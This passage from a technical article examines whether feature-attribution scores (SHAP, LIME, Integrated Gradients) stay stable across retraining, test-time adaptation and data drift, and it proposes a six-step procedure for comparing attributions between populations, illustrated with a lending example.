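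The agreement was still low for most methods. The next table is for retraining with weight decay of 0.001 and the standard activation. Each cell gives the average share of the top five features that kept their place in the top five and their sign, then the share of cases in which all five did:

| Method | Life expectancy (18 features) | Loan applications with added noise (23 features) |
|---|---|---|
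| Gradient | 0.61, 3% | 0.55, 1% |
| LIME | 0.59, 6% | 0.66, 7% |
| SHAP | 0.61, 5% | 0.70, 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94, 90% | 0.94, 90% |

These figures probably understate how much attributions change in ordinary retraining, because both networks started from the same random weights. SmoothGrad does well because of its averaging, but averaging doesn't make it more faithful.

Meyer and colleagues advise practitioners to use smooth activations, to use as much weight decay as accuracy allows, and to continue training the old model instead of retraining from scratch. The first two recommendations are well supported for small networks trained on tabular data. The third is less clear, because retraining from scratch changed the gradients less than continued training did at the heaviest weight decay.

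### Adapting a model without labels

A hospital with a new slide scanner may have no labeled slides for retraining. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during use, using only the unlabeled images. BN-Adapt recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to standardize its internal activity. Tent adjusts the standardization layers to make the predictions more confident. CoTTA updates the network gradually, using a running average of its earlier versions as a guide. T3A leaves the network unchanged but revises the template used to recognize each class, and LAME changes only the predictions, smoothing them across similar images.

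Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, compared 16 such methods and a control without adaptation. They used five networks and two collections of tissue images. In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumors in lymph nodes from five hospitals. In NCT-CRC-HE, it is to sort colorectal tissue into nine classes. For each of 2,958 runs they compared the attribution maps of the same images before and after adaptation, mainly with Integrated Gradients. Their Explanation Stability Index averages six measures:

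$$\text{ESI} = \tfrac16\bigl(\text{SSIM} + \cos + \rho' + \text{IoU} + (1 - \text{KL}) + (1 - \text{EMD})\bigr)$$

SSIM measures how similar the maps look, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and ρ′ is their rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. IoU is the overlap of the top-scored 20% of each map. KL and EMD measure how much the distribution of attribution differs between the two maps, and EMD also accounts for how far attribution would have to move. An index of 1 means nothing changed.

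Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 hides any change that shifts or scales all scores by a constant, so the index can't test scalar or metric invariance. Unrelated maps also score well above zero, which compresses other changes into a narrower range. For two maps of independent random values between 0 and 1, the cosine is about 0.75, the rescaled rank correlation 0.5 and the overlap 0.11.

| Method | Change in AUC | Change in calibration error | ESI |
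|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 |
| LAME | 0.000 | +0.027 | 1.000 |
| CoTTA | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.849 |
| BN-Adapt | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 |

Bahumanya and colleagues conclude that explanation stability is largely separate from accuracy and calibration. After they controlled for the change in AUC, the rank correlation between the index and the change in calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) was only 0.09. They also found 54 runs in which AUC barely changed but calibration error rose by more than 0.05. Of these, 51 used T3A or LAME, which left the maps unchanged.

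But a perfect index for T3A is suspicious. Integrated Gradients explains a model's output, and T3A changed the outputs enough to lower AUC by 0.134. Maps of the adapted outputs would almost certainly have changed too, so the software probably explained the original network both times. If so, doctors who saw these maps would be seeing explanations of a model that no longer made the decisions. This is a more serious problem than an unstable map, and the index can't detect it.

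The benchmark also provides little evidence on whether changed explanations accompany better predictions, because no method raised the average AUC by more than 0.001. Of the 16 methods, 13 changed it by 0.002 or less.

A changed map can be a sign that adaptation worked. Suppose a new scanner doubles all the values that reach one standardization layer. Recomputing the average and spread cancels the doubling, much as instance normalization did for the brain recordings, and the adapted network produces the map that the old scanner's image would have had. The index still records instability, because it compares this map with the unadapted network's map, which the doubling distorted. Scanning the same slide on both machines would allow a fairer comparison.

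The results also differed by network. BN-Adapt lowered the index to 0.479 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.633 for ResNet-50, both convolutional, but left it at 1.000 for the three transformers. The transformers standardize each image separately, so BN-Adapt had nothing to recompute, and the other methods could adjust only a small part of them. These results are therefore not evidence that transformers have more stable explanations.

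### When a model serves as a measuring instrument

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, discusses a closely related problem. Scientists increasingly treat a model's output as a measurement, for example of temperature, but training may produce several accurate models that disagree. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all admissible models agree on it. Admissible models are those that a reasonable person could have obtained from the same training procedure, say with another sample or another set of sensors. In simplified notation, for any two such models m₁ and m₂, every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

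$$m_1(o, c) \approx m_2(o, c)$$

The sign ≈ allows for a change of units. Robustness, by contrast, concerns one model whose input changes by a small amount δ:

$$m(x) \approx m(x + \delta)$$

A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is perfectly robust, while two accurate thermometers can fail the stability test. Suppose the true temperatures are 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, and one thermometer reads 11, 20 and 29 while the other reads 9, 20 and 31. Their mean squared errors are equal (0.67), but the first reads 2 degrees higher than the second when the true temperature is 10 and 2 degrees lower when it is 30.

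Žliobaitė found this kind of pattern in air-quality records. Two linear models estimated temperature from absolute humidity, relative humidity and a pair of gas sensors, with a different pair in each model. They were trained on the first 60% of the records and tested on the last 20%, with the 20% in between left out. The models had similar errors and calibration, and lost similar amounts of accuracy when noise was added to the inputs. Yet the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature. The shift probably contributed. If two least-squares models have equal errors on the training data, the difference between their estimates there can't have a linear trend with the true value, so such a trend in later data must come from the shift or from unequal accuracy.

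The definition and the experiment concern a model's outputs, so applying them to attributions is an inference. Žliobaitė remarks only briefly that explanations of a model are meaningful to the extent that the underlying measurements are stable. The natural extension requires all admissible models to give the same input about the same attribution scores. Stable outputs on real cases don't guarantee this, as the lender's models 2a + b and 3a showed. The outputs would also have to agree on the made-up inputs that SHAP uses.

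Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on how the attributions are used. An applicant wants to know why this particular model rejected them, so it doesn't matter if another model would give different attributions. A biologist who treats attributions as evidence about genes needs them to hold for other accurate models too.

### A real change or an arbitrary choice

Studies of retraining in practice often can't show whether attributions changed because the data changed or because training is unstable. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), SHAP importances drifted more from month to month when the researchers retrained the model on a growing dataset than when they kept it fixed. The extra drift could reflect new kinds of fraud or instability in training. Ozechi found that when a detector was trained on the full history, its top five features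 received 18% of the attribution in the first period, compared with 15% to 17% for detectors trained on shorter periods. That gap is as large as the change in the fixed detector over all four periods, so the choice of training data mattered at least as much as the passage of time.

Feature rankings can also stay stable when the data has changed. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) studied an industrial plant where both the inputs and their relation to the outcome had drifted. The order of the features stayed nearly the same after several updates, and only the size of their importances changed.

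Repeated training is one way to rule out chance as the cause of a change in attributions. Suppose the lender trains 20 models on each year's data, varying the random seed and the sample of cases, and explains each model's prediction for the same applicant using the same reference. If the scores for tenure range from 3 to 5 with last year's data and from 3.5 to 5.5 with this year's, a change from 3.2 to 5.1 between two single models could be due to the seed or the sample. If this year's scores range from 7 to 9, the new data caused the change. The lender has to keep the other settings fixed, since Bensmail showed that the strength of weight decay alone can change the ranking.

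Even then, the relation between tenure and repayment may be the same as before. Suppose the true outcome was always 3a, but last year everybody's tenure equaled their time at the address, and training happened to produce 2a + b. This year some applicants have moved house. For somebody at (3, 1), the outcome is 9 and the old model predicts 7, so retraining leads to 3a. The attribution for the applicant at (4, 4) changes from (6, 3) to (9, 0) because the two formulas give different predictions only on the new data.

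Testing each model on held-out cases from the other year helps to separate these possibilities:

| Explanation of the new attribution | Old model on new cases | New model on old cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training picked another equally good model | As accurate as the new model | As accurate as the old model |
| New data settled an old ambiguity | Less accurate | As accurate as the old model |
| The relation changed | Less accurate | Less accurate |

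A model that is too simple can produce the pattern in the last row even when the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. For the network whose output is flat for inputs above 1, a straight line fitted to inputs below 1 fails above it, and a line fitted above 1 fails below it. Comparing the outcomes of similar old and new cases, as Chen and Xia do, avoids this problem where the two datasets overlap. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) presents a more specific test, TRIPODD, which uses the model's expected error to identify the features whose predictive role has changed.

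All these tests need recorded outcomes, and they can't distinguish between models that agree on every recorded case. If tenure and time at the address are still equal for everyone after the shift, the lender can't tell 2a + b from 3a until it lends to some people with long tenure and a new address.

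## A procedure for testing whether attributions are comparable

No published protocol appears to cover the whole task of comparing attributions between datasets, but researchers have published most of the parts. The six-step procedure in this section combines those parts with the template from psychology. Nobody has tested the combination.

### Step 1: State the comparison

The claim determines what has to match. Suppose the lender has attributions for two populations, A and B, and wants to use them to draw conclusions about the applicants.

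| Comparison | Example | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Tenure counts in favor of more applicants in B | Zero points, and the direction of the slopes |
| Rankings | Tenure outranks time at the address for more applicants in B | Slopes and zero points of both features |
| Sizes | Tenure scores are more spread out in B, so tenure varies more there | Slopes |
| Group averages | Tenure scores average higher in B, so applicants there have longer tenure | Slopes and zero points |

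If the claim is instead about the model, for example that a retrained model gives tenure more weight, a difference in slopes is itself the finding.

The lender should choose the comparison before computing anything. Making four kinds of comparison for each of 20 features gives 80 comparisons, and about four of them will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

### Step 2: Fix everything else and recompute

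The lender should recompute both sets of scores with one model, one output scale, one reference and one way of filling in missing features. (To compare an old model with a retrained one, it should change only the model.) The reference matters most. For f = 2a + b and two populations that average (1, 1) and (3, 1), the average SHAP scores are:

| Reference | First population | Second population | Gap |
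|---|---|---|---|
| Each population's own | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| First population | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Second population | (−4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Equal mixture of both | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |

With separate references, the two extra years of tenure disappear. This happens in every model, not only in linear ones, as long as the software uses marginal values. A score against a population is an average of single comparisons, and swapping the two cases in a single comparison reverses the sign:

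$$\phi_i(x; r) = -\phi_i(r; x)$$

When a population is its own reference, each case in a pair is explained once against the other, so the two scores cancel and every feature averages exactly zero. Comparing these averages between two populations therefore can't reveal a difference.

The same identity explains why the gap is 4 in the last three rows. For any model, the gap in average scores is the same whether the reference is the first population, the second or a mixture of the two. A third population can give a different gap if the model has interactions between features. For example, if the model is x₁x₂ and the features are independent, the gap in the average score for x₁ between the same two populations is 2 with either of them as the reference, but 6 with a third population in which x₂ averages 5. A mixture of the two populations is therefore a sensible default for comparing averages,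 although individual scores still depend on the proportions in the mixture.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) shows the problem for two individuals, using Integrated Gradients. One applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the other earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If the model weighs income equally for both, using each group's average as the baseline gives scores proportional to 10 and 7, so the lower earner gets the higher score. With the first group's average as the baseline for both, the scores are proportional to 10 and 12. Separate baselines shift the difference between the scores by the gradient times the gap between the baselines, here from −2 to 3. The proof assumes a roughly constant gradient, so it covers models that are close to linear. The paper's method takes the baseline from the group and outcome of the applicant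 under review, so scores are comparable within a pair of applicants but not necessarily between pairs.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) deliberately varies the baseline. It explains the same input from each group's baseline, rescales the scores, and uses their variance across baselines as a measure of bias. Like the penalty on gaps between groups' attributions, this variance can be high even if the model applies the same formula to everyone. The calculation is still useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

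The output scale can also distort a comparison. Scores computed on probabilities are compressed where the model is more confident, as comprehensiveness is on familiar texts.

According to Sarpong and Commey, a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same reference, treatment of missing features, path and way of perturbing inputs. The same rule applies to one method used on two datasets. Sarpong and Commey also recommend measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more compute before reporting a disagreement.

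### Step 3: Measure the random variation

Hwang and colleagues separate two sources of variation by changing one random seed at a time. One seed controls model training, and the other controls which reference cases are drawn. Five runs per applicant give ten pairs of explanations to compare.

They measure the difference between the two explanations in a pair by size (the Euclidean distance between the scores) and by ranking (for example, whether the top three features are the same). To judge whether a difference is large, they compare it with a random baseline. For size, the baseline is the typical distance between two random ways of dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features. For ranking, it is the typical difference between two random reorderings of one list, where small changes in order are more likely than large ones.

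The table shows the results for a neural network called FT-Transformer, with 100 randomly drawn reference cases per run:

| Dataset | Pairs above the size baseline | Pairs above the top-three baseline | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

A small change in attribution scores can reorder features whose scores are close together, so explanations that look stable when measured by distance may still rank features differently. If two features score 0.03 and 0.02 in one run and swap scores in the next, while all other scores stay the same, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores is only about 0.014, but one of them may drop out of the top three features.

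The size baseline is also very lenient. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues' formula gives a lowest threshold of about 0.125. If the absolute values of an applicant's scores sum to 0.05, even two unrelated explanations of that size can't be more than 0.1 apart, so the measure could never detect a difference. The ranking baseline has the opposite weakness because it is below the smallest possible change in the top three. Every change therefore exceeds it, and the 49% is just how often the top three changed.

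Using more reference cases lowers that share, from 49% with 100 cases to 19% with 1,600 on Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarizing the training data by 100 typical cases, found by clustering. The runs then agreed much better with each other, but not with the explanation computed from all the training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from that explanation in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. Because the summary is a different reference from the full training data, its stability is not a reason to prefer it.

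A lender comparing two populations needs to know the noise in the difference between their scores, not in each score. If both populations share one reference sample, some or all of the sampling error cancels, as it does between two inputs. The lender can measure the remaining noise by repeating the comparison with new reference samples. The lender can also split one population into random halves and compare them in the same way. Any gap between the halves is noise, so a gap between the two populations has to be clearly larger to count as real.

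A method that returns random scores can serve as another baseline. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) included such a baseline and found SHAP generally more stable than LIME. DiCE, which searches for input changes that would flip the model's decision, did little better than random scores, especially on one dataset.

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, use DiCE differently, to test how much SHAP scores change when the input changes. For each person, they generate changed inputs with several random seeds, pool them, remove duplicates and keep the nearest ones. They then compute SHAP scores for the person and the changed inputs, using the same reference and the log-odds scale, and record how far each feature's score moves. They tested a logistic regression, a neural network and several tree-based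 models on four datasets common in fairness research, and reported stability separately for each group.

A large shift in this test is not necessarily a fault. Suppose the lender rejects applicants who score 9 or less, and the changed input is somebody with 2.5 years in the job and 4 at the address, who scores exactly 9. With reference averages of (1, 1), the results are:

| Applicant | Tenure score before and after | Shift | Shift per year of tenure |
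|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), scores 10 | 4 and 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (5, 4), scores 14 | 8 and 3 | −5 | 2 |

The second applicant's explanation looks five times as fragile only because that applicant was further from rejection. Completeness requires the scores to fall by as much as the output does, so a group with safer applicants would seem to have less stable explanations. Käsbohrer and colleagues report the distance to the decision boundary alongside the shifts, which helps readers spot this. Dividing each shift by the change in the feature gives the slope, which removes the effect here.

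### Step 4: Compare the slopes, then the zero points

For each feature, the lender plots the scores against the feature's values in both populations. It compares the slopes first, then the values at which the scores cross zero. If the model and reference are shared, an additive model always passes, because each score depends only on that feature's value. The lender needs this step when the model has interactions, when it is comparing two models, or when it has only old scores computed with different references.

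Interactions can bend the relation between a feature and its score. Take the savings model again (months times the monthly amount in hundreds of dollars), with a shared reference that averages one month and 100 dollars. Each of three populations has five people, who have saved for one to five months. The monthly amount averages 300 dollars in all three:

| Monthly amount as months rise from 1 to 5 | Scores for months | Slope of the best straight line | Variance the line explains |
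|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 100% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1.5, 4, 7.5, 12 | 3 | 96% |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 | 1 | 74% |

The slopes differ by a factor of three because the relationship between months and amounts differs, even though the model, the reference and the average of each feature are the same. A good fit doesn't rule out this problem, since the line with a slope of 3 explains 96% of the variance. The second and third lines are also wrong at one month, where they give −1 and 1, although everybody who has saved for one month scores 0.

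Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, recommend reporting two diagnostics with any straight-line summary. They fit a line to the model's output, not to the SHAP scores, but the same diagnostics apply to both. Fidelity is the share of the variance that the line explains, and stability measures how little the slopes change when the analyst resamples the cases (1 means not at all). For random forests, the averages on three of their seven datasets were:

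| Dataset | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| Bike rentals | 0.400 | 0.887 |
| California house prices | 0.777 | 0.641 |

The slopes for bike rentals are fairly reproducible but describe less than half of the model's behavior. The line fits better for house prices, but its slopes depend heavily on which cases are sampled. Kim and colleagues also prove that a feature can have high SHAP importance and a slope of zero, for example when the output depends on the feature's square and the feature's values are symmetric around zero.

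If a straight line doesn't fit, the lender can compare curves over the range of values that both populations share. Curves don't account for interactions, though, as the savings example shows. A sign of an interaction is that people with the same value get different scores. This doesn't show up within a single savings population, because everybody who has saved for the same number of months also saves the same amount. But when the lender plots all three populations together, people who have saved for five months score 8, 12 or 4.

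The remedy is to hold the other feature fixed. Among people who save 300 dollars a month, an extra month adds 2 points in any population. If too few people match exactly, the lender can fit an equation that includes the product of the two features. For the savings model it is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 x_1x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12$$

in all three populations. Estimating it requires data in which people with the same number of months save different amounts, so none of the three small populations would be enough by itself.

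The lender must also decide how close two slopes have to be to count as equal. Slopes of 2 and 2.1 produce a gap of 0.5 points over five years. If the lender decides beforehand that gaps of up to 1 point don't matter, it can treat the slopes as equal when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within 1 point of zero. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because small samples rarely produce a significant difference even when the slopes differ.

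### Step 5: Restrict the claims to the features that pass

If some features pass and others fail, the lender can still make the planned claim about those that pass, as psychologists do when they accept partial invariance. If months and monthly amounts fail, it should not compare their scores separately, but it may still be able to compare the sum of the two scores.

Two people each save 200 dollars a month, one for three months and the other for five. Their scores for months were 2 and 4 with one reference and 4 and 8 with another, so the gap between them was 2 with the first reference and 4 with the second. Their combined scores for months and amount are 6 and 10 with the first reference and 4 and 8 with the second, a gap of 4 both times. The gap stays the same because completeness fixes the total, and only the split between the two features depends on the interaction. Combining scores works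 whenever the combined features interact only with each other.

Claims about direction also need to be limited to features with a clear direction. Kim and colleagues treat a direction as clear only if the confidence interval for the slope excludes zero. Among the features SHAP ranked highest, 64% had a clear direction in the bike rental data and 100% in the power plant data.

Hwang and colleagues suggest counting a feature among a person's most important only if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs, a cutoff they call illustrative. In the German Credit data, three features met the cutoff for the median applicant, but none did for an applicant with a predicted 94% risk of bad credit. For that applicant, the feature "number of existing credits" ranked from 2nd to 11th across runs, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

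### Step 6: Report the choices

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they offer as a suggestion and not as an agreed standard. These are the items that matter most for a comparison, filled in for the lender:

| Item | What the lender would report |
|---|---|
| Model and output (1) | f = 2a + b, explained in points and not as a yes/no decision |
| Features and display (2) | Two columns, with signed scores and no rescaling |
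| Reference (3) | An equal mixture of both populations, the same 1,000 cases for each |
| Missing features (4) | Marginal values |
| Sampling of feature subsets (5) | All four subsets, so no sampling |
| Randomness (7) | Five reference samples, the seeds, and the range of the gap between populations |
| Known failure modes (10) | Any correlation between tenure and time at the address |

If one study reports a score for each category of occupation and another reports a single score for occupation, readers can't compare the results without knowing how to combine the category scores.

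The entry on randomness needs care even when the algorithm is exact. In one example, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit model using an exact algorithm and 1,000 reference cases, and report no sampling error. The algorithm is exact for those 1,000 cases, but if they are a sample from the training data, another sample would give slightly different scores.

The checklist is meant for a single set of attributions. For a comparison, the lender should also report how it selected the explained inputs in each population, the margin it used for the slopes, and which features failed.

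### Comparable scores can still be unfaithful

Scores can pass every test above and still carry no information about the model. For example, software could ignore the model and return each feature's distance from the reference average, (a − 1, b − 1). These scores have the same slope and zero point in every population and never vary between runs, but they would be the same for f = 2a + b and f = a + 2b.

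The eighth item on the checklist is a sanity check, such as replacing the model's parameters with random ones. If the attribution scores hardly change, they can't support strong claims about what the model has learned. The ninth item is at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

The faithfulness measure has to suit the kind of score. Infidelity, one of the measures Sarpong and Commey list, changes the input slightly, multiplies each feature's change by its score, and compares the sum with the actual change in the output. If the lender's applicant had one year less at both their job and their address, the gradient (2, 1) would correctly predict a drop of 3 points. The SHAP scores (4, 3) would predict a drop of 7, because they cover the applicant's whole distance from the reference rather than one year. Dividing each score by that distance, which is 2 years for the job and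 3 for the address, gives (2, 1) again.
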